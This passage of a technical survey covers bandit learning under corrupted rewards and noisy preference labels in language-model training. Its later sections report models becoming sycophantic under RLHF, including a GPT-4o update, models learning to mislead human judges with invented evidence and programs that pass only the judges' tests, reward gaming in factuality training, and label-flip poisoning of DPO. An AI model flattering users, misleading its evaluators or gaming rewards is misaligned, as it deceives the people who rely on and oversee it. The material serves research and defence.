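Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a point on the standard bell curve. Under the weakest assumption, 1% contamination could offset the 0.10 gap between A and B.

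A limit on the variance can be hard to justify. Basu and colleagues describe a beekeeper who compares treatments for parasitic mites by counting the dead ones. If the counts followed the usual Poisson model with a mean of 100, their standard deviation would be 10, but in the cited data it is above 200. Some weeks may really have had huge numbers of dead mites, or the beekeeper may have miscounted, and it is impossible to tell which from the counts alone.

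The Gaussian row can use the median because a Gaussian distribution is symmetric, so its mean and median are equal. According to Agrawal and colleagues, if a symmetric distribution also has a single peak, the median has the smallest worst-case bias of all estimates that move with the data when every reading shifts by the same amount. Asymmetric rewards add a second error, the difference between the mean and the quantity that the robust estimate measures. Agrawal and colleagues leave that case open. *Huber-based Robust System Identification with Near-Optimal Guarantees Across Independent and Adversarial Regimes* (2026) faces the same difficulty in estimating how a physical system evolves. It requires symmetric disturbances because its method limits the influence of large errors, which would otherwise bias the estimate.

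A learner can compute a median without knowing ε, but it cannot say how accurate that median is. Luo and Gao (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, study Gaussian data with a standard deviation of 1. If ε is known, the best confidence interval has a length of order 1/√n + ε. If the statistician knows only that ε is at most 5%, the best length is of order

1/√(log n) + 1/√(log(1/ε))

even when the data contain no contamination at all. For 10,000 clean readings, the two formulas give 0.01 and 0.33. Halving the second figure would take about 10¹⁶ readings. The data cannot reveal ε because false readings may look just like honest ones.

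Agrawal and colleagues prove that an algorithm without an upper limit on ε below one half cannot guarantee logarithmic regret. When ε is exactly one half, contamination can mix each arm's rewards equally with the other's, so the two arms look identical.

### CRIMED and Gaussian rewards

CRIMED, the algorithm of Agrawal and colleagues, aims for low clean regret when rewards are Gaussian with a known variance. It can succeed only if every gap is larger than

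2σΦ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε)))

which is twice the bias in the last row of the table, so this is again the requirement of a positive effective gap. With σ = 0.5, the smallest permitted gap is about 0.013 at a contamination rate of 1%, 0.14 at 10% and 0.97 at 40%. A gap of 0.10 is large enough up to a rate of about 7.4%.

CRIMED gives each arm an index that rises with the evidence against it, and pulls the arm with the lowest index. For an arm behind the leader, the index is the number of pulls multiplied by a KL divergence, plus the logarithm of that number. The divergence compares the arm with the leader under the contamination that would make them look most alike, so it counts only differences that false readings could not have produced. Because contamination may have hidden part of the true gap, CRIMED first adds the smallest permitted gap to the observed difference between the medians.

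For every ε below one half, the number of times CRIMED pulls each inferior arm approaches log T divided by this divergence as T grows. No algorithm that performs well on all such problems can achieve a lower rate. For a gap of 0.10 and σ = 0.5, the formula gives about 460 pulls in 10,000 rounds without contamination and 720 with 1% contamination. A very large gap reduces the number of pulls less than it would with clean rewards, because even a very low reading may be false.

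In simulations with three arms, the clean means were 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, and 1% of readings were false. In one setting, the false readings centred on 10 for the two worse arms and −20 for the best. The best arm therefore had the lowest observed mean, 0.79, compared with 0.89 and 0.99 for the others. A version of the algorithm that used plain averages and ignored contamination had linear regret. CRIMED and the earlier robust algorithm of Basu and colleagues both had logarithmic regret, but CRIMED's was lower. The results were similar when the false readings came from a distribution with no mean.

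### Trimmed means and sub-Gaussian rewards

Restaurant reports of 0 or 1 are not Gaussian. *Mean-based Best Arm Identification in Stochastic Bandits under Reward Contamination* (Mukherjee, Chen and colleagues, 2021) covers all sub-Gaussian rewards, a broader class that includes these reports and all other bounded rewards. The learner must identify the arm with the highest mean at a chosen confidence level, using as few pulls as possible. The paper assumes an oblivious adversary and a positive effective gap.

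They give two algorithms, SE-CBAI and G-CBAI. SE-CBAI works like the elimination algorithm of Altschuler and colleagues but uses trimmed means instead of medians. G-CBAI compares the current leader with the rival whose confidence interval overlaps the leader's most, and pulls whichever has the wider interval. It stops when the intervals no longer overlap. As the permitted chance of error approaches zero, its number of pulls is within a constant factor of the lower bound, provided the problem is hard enough that the initial sample does not account for most of the pulls.

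That initial sample is (8/ε²) log(1/δ) pulls of each arm. At 95% confidence, this is about 2,400 pulls per arm when ε is 10%, but 240,000 when ε is 1%. Less contamination should not make the problem harder, so the requirement must come from the method. Since ε only has to be an upper limit on the contamination rate, the learner can choose a larger value to shorten the initial sample, but this increases the bias.

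The theorem's trimmed mean also removes only a share of ε/2 from each end, which is not enough if all the false readings lie on the same side. Suppose 100 of 1,000 readings are false and equal to one million. Trimming 50 from each end leaves 50 false ones, and the average of the remaining 900 readings is above 55,000. Trimming slightly more than ε from each end solves the problem and should leave a bias of the same order.

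*Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) uses a related estimate. It sets a lower and an upper cutoff from half of the readings, moves any value in the other half outside the cutoffs to the nearer one, and then takes the average. Its version allows for random variation in the number of false readings, and it also needs ε as an input.

Niss and Tewari use robust estimates of the mean in UCB, aiming for low regret rather than a final choice of arm. With sub-Gaussian rewards and a small enough ε, clean regret is at most of order √(KT log T). In simulations of short runs, their algorithms beat UCB1, Exp3, EXP3++ and Tsallis-INF in some settings, including some where contamination exceeded the assumed cap.

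Mukherjee and colleagues compared medians with trimmed means under 10% contamination. On four Gaussian arms, elimination by medians needed slightly fewer pulls than elimination by trimmed means, as the median's smaller bias would suggest. Trimmed means did better on two arms with log-normal rewards, which have a long upper tail. Those arms have means of about 4.48 and 5.87 but medians of only 2.72 and 2.86, so a learner that uses medians has a much smaller gap to detect. The theorems do not cover this test because log-normal rewards are not sub-Gaussian.

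G-CBAI needed the fewest pulls in the main tests, but with narrower confidence intervals than the theory requires. With the proven intervals, SE-CBAI did better. Two of the tests simulated Gaussian rewards around means taken from real data, one using ratings of *New Yorker* cartoon captions and the other using measurements of cancer drug candidates. In both, the researchers chose contamination that left the best arm in first place, so these tests measure how quickly the algorithms find an arm that still ranks first. The simulations of CRIMED include contamination that moves the best arm from first place to last.

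## Known distortions and verified rewards

Medians and trimmed means stop helping once contamination can hide the gap between the two best arms. The learner then needs information from outside its feedback. This can be exact knowledge of how the feedback distorts each arm's rewards, or the ability to request some uncorrupted rewards. Either can be enough to find the true best arm, even if another arm appears best for the whole run.

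### Undoing a known flip rate

Suppose each visitor reverses their 0/1 report with probability p. A report of 1 then comes either from a satisfied visitor who told the truth or from a disappointed one who did not, so an arm with a clean mean of μ has

observed mean = (1 − p)μ + p(1 − μ) = p + (1 − 2p)μ

As before, the arms keep their order if they share a reversal rate p below one half, but here each gap shrinks to 1 − 2p times its original size. The order can change when the rates differ. If visitors to A reverse 35% of their reports and visitors to B reverse 10%, the observed means are 0.56 for A and 0.58 for B, so B looks better.

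A learner that knows the rates can solve the formula for the clean mean:

clean mean = (observed mean − p) / (1 − 2p)

This gives 0.21/0.30 = 0.70 for A and 0.48/0.80 = 0.60 for B, which restores the right order. Using the average rate of 0.225 for both gives about 0.61 and 0.65, which leaves B ahead. Any other common rate below one half would also leave B ahead, because the same increasing formula would apply to both restaurants.

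The ranking therefore depends on how the rates differ, and a rough estimate of that difference can be enough. If the learner has the correct rate for B, any assumed rate for A above 0.20 ranks A first. But if it knows only that A's rate is below one half, A's clean mean could be anything from 0.56 to 1.

### One known function per arm

In their work on corrupt bandits, Gajane and colleagues generalise this correction to any known function g that maps an arm's true mean to its observed mean. Each arm can have its own g, provided it is continuous and either always increasing or always decreasing. The learner can therefore correct for a flip rate above one half if it knows the rate. At exactly one half, every arm's observed mean is 0.5, so the learner cannot recover the true means.

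Randomised response can also use different rates for the two answers. If a disappointed visitor reports truthfully with probability p₀₀ and a satisfied one with probability p₁₁, then

observed mean = 1 − p₀₀ + (p₀₀ + p₁₁ − 1)μ

The factor multiplying μ equals the J that Rad and colleagues use for automatic checkers. The formula also covers lost clicks, where p₀₀ is 1 because a lack of interest never registers as a click.

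The earlier fraud world, in which a quarter of A's reports are fake zeros, fits this model too. A site that knows the share can divide A's observed mean of 0.525 by 0.75 to get the true mean of 0.70. The honest world would produce the same reports, but the site can rule it out because it knows that a quarter of them are fake.

The UCB version of the algorithm builds a confidence interval around each arm's observed mean, converts the interval to the scale of clean rewards, and pulls the arm with the highest upper end. In the simpler form of this version, an arm with 1,000 pulls near round 10,000 has an observed interval that extends about 0.089 on either side of the mean. Conversion widens this to 0.30 for A and 0.11 for B, so the learner pulls A more often to make up for its noisier reports. A Thompson sampling version converts its random draws in the same way.

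Converting each reward separately and passing the results to an ordinary bandit algorithm can cause two problems. With a flip rate of 0.35, a report of 0 becomes −1.17 and a report of 1 becomes 2.17, so an algorithm designed for rewards between 0 and 1 will underestimate the uncertainty in A's average. If g is curved, the average of the converted rewards can be wrong even with unlimited data.

Gajane and colleagues compared these methods on ten arms, with a clean mean of 0.9 for the best arm and 0.8 for the rest. Reports matched the true reward 60% of the time for the best arm and 90% of the time for the others, so the observed mean was 0.58 for the best arm and 0.74 for the others. Over 100,000 rounds, their algorithms had lower regret than the reward-by-reward conversion, and the gap grew over time. They also included standard algorithms that treated the reports as true rewards, to show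 that these cannot solve the problem.

Knowing the rule that distorts individual rewards is not always the same as knowing g. With 0/1 rewards, the mean determines the whole distribution, so knowing one means knowing the other. But the recording system that cut every reward above 0.6 down to 0.6 would produce identical records for an arm that gives a reward of 0.6 half the time and an arm that gives a reward of 1 half the time. Knowing about the cap does not help to tell these arms apart.

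### What noisy reports cost

Inverting the distortion corrects the means but does not restore lost information. Gajane and colleagues prove that, for any algorithm that does well on all such problems, long-run regret grows at least as fast as

sum over suboptimal arms of Δᵢ(log T) / d(λᵢ, gᵢ(μ_best))

Here λᵢ is arm i's observed mean, and d is the KL divergence between two 0/1 distributions with the given means. The formula compares arm i's observed mean with the observed mean it would have if its true mean equaled the best arm's. For B, with a flip rate of 0.10, these means are 0.58 and 0.66.

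In a run of 10,000 rounds, the formula gives about 670 pulls of B, compared with 410 if no reports were flipped. If B's flip rate were 0.35, the formula would give about 5,060 pulls. These figures are rough because the theorem describes very long runs. A's flip rate does not appear in the term for B, since a good learner eventually pulls A often enough to average out the noise in A's reports. Both algorithms match the bound's leading term as T grows.

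If every arm's rewards are flipped with the same probability p, the number of pulls needed to tell two arms apart grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2p)². Randomised response flips reports deliberately to protect privacy, so it requires these extra pulls. A satisfied visitor is (1 − p)/p times as likely to report 1 as a disappointed one. The closer this ratio is to 1, the less anyone can infer from the report.

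| Flip rate | Ratio (1 − p)/p | Observed gap between A and B | Pulls needed, compared with honest reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 9 | 0.08 | 1.6 times |
| 0.25 | 3 | 0.05 | 4 times |
| 0.35 | 1.9 | 0.03 | 11 times |
| 0.45 | 1.2 | 0.01 | 100 times |
| 0.49 | 1.04 | 0.002 | 2,500 times |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0 | No number is enough |

Local differential privacy, the formal standard that Gajane and colleagues use, caps this ratio at R. The most informative scheme it allows flips each report with probability 1/(1 + R). A site that collected true answers and added noise only to its own outputs could learn faster, but its visitors would have to trust it with those answers.

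### Where the rates come from

The designer of a privacy scheme chooses the flip rates, but in most other cases someone has to estimate them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same inversion to language models that learn from an automatic checker. The method takes the checker's reward of 0 or 1, subtracts the rate at which the checker accepts wrong answers, and divides the result by 1 minus the sum of that rate and the rate at which it rejects correct answers. The two rates must add up to less than 1. If each is 0.4, an accepted answer gets a corrected reward of 3 and a rejected one gets −2, which makes training unstable.

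A common training method also cancels the correction. It subtracts the average reward in a group of answers and divides by the spread, so adjusting every reward with the same two rates doesn't change the result. For the same reason, correcting both arms with the same flip rate could not put A back ahead of B. Cai and colleagues therefore apply their correction after this normalization.

A second correction needs only the rate at which the checker rejects correct answers. If this rate is 0.2, an accepted answer gets a weight of 0.2 and a rejected one gets −0.8. The average weight is then zero for correct answers and below zero for wrong ones, so training still moves in the right direction on average. In tests on mathematics problems, both corrections outperformed training with the raw rewards, and the second was more stable under heavy noise. Both remained effective in tests where the noise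 did not follow the assumed model.

To estimate the rate of wrong rejections, Cai and colleagues have a small language model recheck a random sample of rejected answers. They count every accepted answer as correct. Applied to 100 reports on A, the same method would find about 24.5 satisfied visitors among the negative reports and count all 56 positive reports as satisfied. It would therefore put the flip rate for satisfied visitors at 30% instead of 35%.

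*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects that measuring a checker's error rates requires answers whose correctness is already known. It also warns that wrong acceptances become more common as a model learns to satisfy partial checks, which would make earlier estimates outdated. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* found no such growth, but the checker's errors clustered on particular tasks, so a correction based on even a stable average rate would be wrong for many tasks.

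### Buying clean rewards

A site that can check some reports can also learn directly from the true rewards it finds. In *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021), the learner can request a verified reward in any round, through a secure channel or an audit. The attacker sees every pull and can change any reward except a verified one.

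Their simplest algorithm, Secure-ETC (for "explore, then commit"), verifies every pull until it has identified the best arm. It then pulls that arm for the rest of the run and ignores all further feedback, so corrupting later rewards cannot affect its choices. The chance of choosing the wrong arm is at most 1/T, so this risk adds at most about 1 to expected regret.

Arm elimination can serve as the first phase. For the three restaurants and a million rounds, it needs about 11,050 checks each of A and B and 1,230 of D. These 23,300 checks cover 2.3% of the rounds, and regret is about 1,470, the same as with honest reports. With ten million rounds, the number of checks rises only to about 27,200. But with 10,000 rounds, the learner would verify every pull and still not be able to tell which of A and B is better.

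In general, Secure-ETC needs on the order of Σ(log T)/Δᵢ² checks. Rangi and colleagues also give a version of UCB that mixes exploration with pulls of the leading arm and has the same order of regret and checks. They prove that logarithmic regret requires at least order log T checks. If the attacker sets every unverified reward to 0, only the verified rewards carry information, and with fewer checks the chance of choosing the wrong arm falls too slowly for logarithmic regret.

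A fixed number of checks, B, cannot protect against an unlimited attacker in every problem. Rangi and colleagues prove that regret can then be at least of order T√(K/B). With 300 checks on three arms, for example, a gap of about 0.1 may go undetected. This is consistent with the result for Secure-ETC, which uses more checks when the gaps are smaller. If each check counts as one unit of regret, the worst-case sum of checks and regret is at least of order T^(2/3), or about 10,000 for a million rounds, ignoring constants.

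The learner can do better if the attacker has a limited corruption budget C and must choose the corruption before the learner pulls an arm. Secure-BARBAR verifies the first B/K pulls of each arm, then runs BARBAR while limiting how far each epoch's average can differ from the arm's verified average, however large C is. With 1,000 verified pulls per arm and 95% confidence, the limit is about 0.043 plus one sixteenth of the arm's estimated gap.

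Ignoring logarithms and the number of arms, the corruption term in the regret bound is the smaller of C and T/√B. With B = 10,000 checks in T = 1,000,000 rounds, T/√B is 10,000, so the checks improve the guarantee only when C exceeds 10,000. Rangi and colleagues outline a similar result for attackers that act after the pull, but it requires the learner to know C, and they leave the case of unknown C open.

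### Sharing checks among learners

Several learners can save effort by sharing verified rewards. In Shi's cooperative bandits, each of N learners chooses an arm and, before seeing any feedback, decides whether to verify its reward. The team shares every verified reward and uses only these rewards to calculate a confidence interval for each arm. When one arm's lower bound reaches the upper bounds of all the others, everyone switches to that arm for good.

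For rewards with a single objective, the team needs about

8 × (K/Δ_min²) × log(2KNT/δ)

checks, where δ is the permitted chance of failure. With the three restaurants, a million rounds and a 5% chance of failure, one learner needs about 44,600 checks. A team of ten needs about 50,200 in total, or roughly 5,000 each. Sharing verified rewards does not multiply the damage from corruption, as sharing raw reports can.

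The resulting regret bound does not depend on the corruption budget, even if the adversary can corrupt a fixed share of all rewards. However, one step in the proof is doubtful because it assumes that the unverified rounds before the team switches add no more regret than they would with clean feedback. Corrupted reports could mislead the learners during those rounds. Doing all the checks at the start avoids this problem.

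The site must decide whether to verify a visitor's satisfaction before the report arrives, because choosing what to check based on the reports can mislead. Suppose the flip rates are 0.35 for A and 0.10 for B, and the site checks only favourable reports. It would find that about 81% of the visitors behind A's favourable reports were really satisfied, compared with 93% for B. B would again look better than A, even though every check was accurate.

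### If the checks can be corrupted

These guarantees assume that every verified reward is true. If a rival can bribe the auditors, the checks are another source of corrupted feedback, and the two-worlds argument applies to them too. A few false checks can do lasting damage because the learner relies on them heavily. For example, the early attack on arm elimination works just as well on verified rewards. In a million rounds, about 215 false ones are enough to make the learner discard A. It then commits to B, ignores all later reports on A, and loses nearly 100,000.

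A learner that cannot fully trust any one source may still be able to compare several. Everitt and colleagues call feedback "decoupled" when the learner can find out about one option while choosing another. In an ordinary bandit, only pulling A provides information about A, so the learner has nothing to check a false report against. With decoupled feedback, the house robot from the earlier example could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful.

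Everitt and colleagues assume that at most q sources are corrupt and that every clean source reports an option's true reward. The learner can then identify that reward if it has at least one source it knows to be clean, or more than 2q sources of any kind. If two sources are corrupt, a total of five is enough because the three clean ones agree and form a majority, whereas four could split two against two.

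Visitors' reports of a restaurant vary, so even clean sources would agree only approximately. Suppose five survey companies report averages of 0.52, 0.53, 0.69, 0.70 and 0.71 for A, and at most two are corrupt. The median, 0.69, must lie within the range of the clean averages. But if the sources are instead review sites and the same bots post on all five, all five may be corrupt, and adding more sites of the same kind will not help. If every source can be corrupt in a consistent way, the no-free-lunch theorem applies again.

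Some kinds of feedback meet these conditions more easily than others. A supervisor working from a laboratory known to be free of sensor faults can assess many situations. An agent that infers what a person wants by watching them act usually learns only about nearby options, so it may have too few independent views of each one. Everitt and colleagues also assume that the corruption does not change over time, and they leave open what happens if the agent can influence it.

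### Choosing at random among good-looking arms

Everitt and colleagues offer another remedy for cases without clean or independent feedback. A "quantilising" agent tries every option, then stays with one picked at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold, rather than the one with the highest observed reward. This helps if many options are good and few are corrupt.

In the earlier example of ten arms, where corruption swapped the highest and lowest rewards, picking the arm with the highest observed reward earned 0.1 per round. A learner that picks at random one of the five arms showing at least 0.6, and stays with it, earns 0.62 per round on average. But it has a one in five chance of picking the arm whose true reward is 0.1, and without corruption it would average 0.80, while picking the highest observed reward would earn 1.0. Its regret therefore still grows in proportion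 to T.

Their theorem requires good options to be common. For every value x between 0 and 1, at most a share x of the options may have a true reward below x. If at most q of n options are corrupt, a threshold of 1 − √(q/n) limits long-run regret per round to

1 − (1 − √(q/n))²

This is about 0.06 when one option in 1,000 is corrupt but 0.82 when one in three is, so the method helps little when choosing among three restaurants.

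In a simulation, an agent moved around a grid of 25 tiles. One tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0, and one, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, spent almost all its time on the false tile. With four goals, it earned a true reward of about 0.01 per step, while the quantilising agent earned 0.77 using the theorem's threshold of 0.8. With one goal, the quantilising agent earned only 0.05, although choosing equally between the goal and the false tile would average 0.45. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 raised its reward to 0.38. Most tiles had a reward of only 0.1, so the grid did not satisfy the theorem's assumption about good options.

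## Corrupted preference labels in training language models

Much of the feedback used to train language models consists of comparisons instead of numerical rewards. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, which is easier than scoring each answer consistently. A label is false if it marks the worse answer as better, and the learner has to rank the answers using a mixture of true and false labels.

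### Learning from duels

Each such comparison is a round of a duelling bandit, the problem introduced earlier in which the learner sees only which of two arms wins. The usual model gives each arm a hidden reward r and assumes that

P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

where σ, the link function, turns a difference in reward into a probability. Language-model training mostly uses σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which gives the Bradley–Terry model. If raters prefer answer A to answer B 60% of the time, A's reward is higher by ln(0.60/0.40), or about 0.41.

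Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can be described as a contextual duelling bandit problem. The prompt is the context, the possible answers are the arms, and a rater's choice decides the duel. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) analyses RLHF this way, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. In practice, developers usually fit a reward model to the comparisons and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the labelled pairs.

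The best answer is the one with the highest r, which also wins more than half of its duels against any other answer. If preferences don't come from hidden rewards, there may be no such answer, because raters can prefer A to B, B to D, and D to A. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) lists several other ways to define the best answer. A Condorcet winner beats every other answer more than half the time, while a Borda winner has the highest average chance of beating the others. These can be different answers. If A beats both B and D 51% of the time and B beats D 90% of the time, A is the Condorcet winner, but B is the Borda winner, with an average of 69.5%.

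### When false labels reverse a majority

Suppose raters truly prefer A to B 60% of the time. If each label flips with probability ε, whichever answer won, the flip formula for single rewards gives A an observed share of wins of 0.60 − 0.20ε, which stays above one half until ε reaches 50%. If only A's wins flip, with probability f, A's share is 0.60(1 − f), and B has the majority once f exceeds 1/6.

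| Error | Share of all labels that are false | A's observed share | A's lead in fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60% | 0.41 |
| A quarter of all labels flip | 25% | 55% | 0.20 |
| One in six of A's wins flips | 10% | 50% | 0 |
| A quarter of A's wins flip | 15% | 45% | −0.20 |

The one-sided error in the last row produces fewer false labels than the random error in the second row, yet it reverses the order of A and B. The share of A's wins that must be mislabeled to cause this reversal depends on how strongly raters prefer A. If they truly prefer A 90% of the time, the share must exceed 44%, but if they prefer it only 51% of the time, 2% is enough.

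Random flips slow learning, as they do with single rewards, but the noise averages out with enough data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports an experiment in which 33.6% of 300,000 labels differed from their noiseless versions. The predicted scaling trend still appeared, with a slightly looser fit. The labels were drawn at random from a Bradley–Terry-type model, so errors were most common between nearly equal answers, and the wrong label was never more likely than the right one.

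Even random flips can put the wrong answer first if their rate varies between pairs. Suppose answer A beats B 60% of the time, A beats D 90% of the time and B beats D 86% of the time. If 40% of the labels on A against D flip at random, A still wins 58% of those duels, so every majority is still correct. But over 100 duels of each pair, A now averages 118 wins and B averages 126. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of duels per pair ranks answers by their total wins, so it puts B first. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that raters disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts, and treats learning accurate rewards from such uneven noise as an open problem.

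### From flattered raters to flattering models

Raters who prefer flattering answers make errors in the same direction on many prompts, so collecting more labels from them does not remove the bias. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse prompts that contain a false belief, where some answers agree with the belief and others correct it. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices, the reward model favours agreement on average exactly when the average log-odds that raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one are positive.

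A few pairs in which raters firmly reject a false answer can outweigh a mild preference for flattery in the rest. If agreement wins 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten but only 1% of the time in the tenth, its average log-odds are about −0.09. The reward model then slightly favours correction, even though agreement wins most comparisons.

Training can turn a small bias in the reward into a large change in behaviour. In the idealised form of RLHF that Shapira and colleagues study, the trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to

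starting probability × e^(β × fitted reward)

where β measures how hard training pushes towards high reward. Suppose the starting model produces A and B equally often and β is 10. With honest labels, A's lead of 0.41 makes it 98% of the answers. If a quarter of A's wins flip, B leads by 0.20 and makes up 88% of the answers, although it won only 55% of the observed duels.

Shapira and colleagues tested the mechanism on factual questions to which they had added a user's mistaken belief. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger set of candidates made the output more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others. The prompts were designed to invite flattery,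 so the 30–40% figure does not estimate the rate in ordinary use.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o released on April 25, 2025 made the model noticeably more sycophantic, and the company began withdrawing it three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

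### A budget of flipped labels

Di and colleagues study errors of a different kind, in which an adversary flips at most C labels over T duels. It sees both chosen answers and the true label before deciding whether to flip it. Each answer has d known features, and its reward is a linear function of them. Their algorithm, RCDB (robust contextual duelling bandits), works as follows:

1. It estimates the reward function from past duels, giving each duel a weight of min(1, α/u). Here u is the learner's uncertainty about the difference between the two answers at the time of the duel.
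2. It scores every available pair by adding the two estimated rewards and a bonus that grows with u. It then shows the pair with the highest score.
3. It records the label, which may be false, and calculates the new duel's weight.

As in the earlier algorithm for linear bandits, the weights limit the damage from a false label on an unfamiliar kind of comparison. RCDB sets α to √d/(C√κ), so a larger budget C shrinks the weights, and the allowance for false labels in the confidence interval does not grow with C. The constant κ is the lowest slope of the link function over the possible reward differences. It is small when some duels are very one-sided, because a nearly certain result reveals little about the size of the difference.

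The regret, which counts the true reward gaps of both chosen answers, is at most of order

d√T/κ + dC/κ

up to logarithms. Di and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this order for general link functions.

With ten features and rewards between −1 and 1, κ is about 0.1 in the Bradley–Terry model. Ignoring constants and logarithms, 1,000 false labels in a million duels add 100,000 to the bound, as much as ordinary learning does. With 40,000 false labels (4%), the bound reaches 4 million, the most any learner could lose. Flipping one in six of A's wins makes 10% of the labels on that pair false. If raters have a common bias that affects a fixed fraction of all labels, the bound grows in proportion to T, as the earlier budget-based bounds do.

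For the Bradley–Terry link, a second version of the algorithm uses the link's slope at each duel instead of its lowest slope. This removes κ from the main term in T, but not from the corruption term, because the adversary can use its flips on one-sided duels.

If C is unknown, the learner must choose a tolerance in advance. A tolerance of √T, or 1,000 labels in a million, leaves the order of the regret unchanged. Once the number of false labels exceeds the tolerance, the regret may grow in proportion to T. The experiments used synthetic data. *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* (2026) studies a similar budget when labels also arrive late.

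### Which ranking each method recovers

Most recent methods for language models work with a fixed set of labelled pairs, so the learner cannot ask for another comparison. Robust DPO assumes that every label flips with the same known probability ε and, much like the flip correction for single rewards, adjusts the training loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss with the label as given − ε × loss with the label reversed] / (1 − 2ε)

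If a quarter of all labels flip, the correction turns A's observed share of 55% back into 60% and recovers the order of the original labels. But if only A's wins flip, also at a rate of 25%, the same correction lowers A's observed share from 45% to 40%, which makes the wrong order look more certain.

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) allows the label error rate to depend on whether the first or second answer in a pair is better. Its method, SymPO, does not require these rates to be known, as long as both are below one half. It uses a loss whose values for a label and its reverse always add up to the same constant. In theory, SymPO recovers a reward that ranks answers in the same order as the majority of clean labels, which is enough to improve on the starting model.

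Showing each answer first equally often protects against a bias toward one position, but not against a preference for a particular kind of content. Suppose A truly beats B in 60% of comparisons, but a quarter of the first answer's wins are recorded as losses. If A and B appear first equally often, A's observed share is 57.5%, so A still ranks above B. If A always appears first, its share falls to 45%, and swapping the positions after the labels are collected cannot restore the lost wins. Nishimori and colleagues mention an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answers to those of an older model, regardless of quality. That annotator mislabels every pair in which the older model's answer is better, so the error rate on those pairs exceeds the theorem's limit of one half.

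*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) assumes that an attacker flips at most K labels. For a simple class of policies, flipping a label changes the training gradient by an amount that depends only on the difference between the two answers' features. The paper's method, Trim-K, removes the K pairs with the largest differences, whether or not their labels are false. It is designed to produce a result close to what DPO would have learned from the full set of clean labels, so it keeps any bias in those labels. It also cannot identify false labels among repeated comparisons of the same two answers, since these all have the same feature difference.

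In a test on 160,000 training pairs, Yang and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels. When the attack concentrated on the pairs that Trim-K is designed to remove, the distance from the policy trained on clean labels was 0.018 with Trim-K, compared with 0.155 with ordinary DPO. Against an attack aimed at a chosen target policy, the distance was 0.118 for a version of Trim-K with an added penalty on large changes and 0.130 for DPO with the same penalty. Trim-K needs an upper limit on the number of flips, and it discards good data if that limit is set too high.

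*PORT* (2026) surveys other versions of DPO, several of which give less weight to suspect pairs. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tests such a method under random label flips and under flips that favor shorter answers.

Shapira and colleagues address bias in the raters' judgements. They subtract a penalty from the reward of answers that agree with a false belief, just large enough to keep training from making the model more sycophantic. If B is the flattering answer in the earlier example, the penalty is 0.20 and the model again produces A and B equally often. The method therefore recovers the starting model's behaviour but not the true order of the answers. It also needs a reliable way to tell which beliefs are false and which answers agree with them.

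### Higher approval without more correct answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the effects of training a model to win approval from imperfect judges. They trained models with about seven billion parameters on two tasks. One was to answer questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for the choice, and the other was to write programs. For 250 questions per task, people then judged outputs from before and after training. The 35 judges of the reading task had three minutes per question, and the ten student programmers who judged the programs had ten minutes for each.

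| Task and training reward | Change in human approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs that judges accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model from general chat preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% before, 48.2% after | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
| Questions, reward model from judgements of this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% before, 58.5% after | 41.0% before, 65.1% after |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% before, 45.7% after | Up 18.3 points |

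Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. In the second, the judges ended up doing worse than chance. The trained models learned to invent or select evidence for wrong answers, and to write programs that passed the judges' tests but failed others. The time limits probably made the judges easier to mislead, since the correct answers came from people with no time limit. But rushed judgements are common in practice, and nobody had asked the models to deceive.

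Automatic graders can cause a similar problem. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reran FactGRPO, a training method whose reward rises with the number of supported claims in an answer. The reward went up as the model added true but irrelevant claims. Accuracy rose from 3.4% to 5.2% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but fell sharply on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions.

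### Where the bandit model stops fitting

A bandit learner can pull the same arm thousands of times, but a language model rarely gives the same long answer twice, so it has to generalise from the answers raters have seen. Labelling errors on one kind of prompt can therefore affect its answers to prompts nobody has labelled.

The bandit algorithms in earlier sections rely on a limit on corruption or on a fixed rule for how it works. In the experiment of Wen and colleagues, however, training changed the answers in ways that made the judges less accurate, so error rates measured before training would have been too low afterwards.

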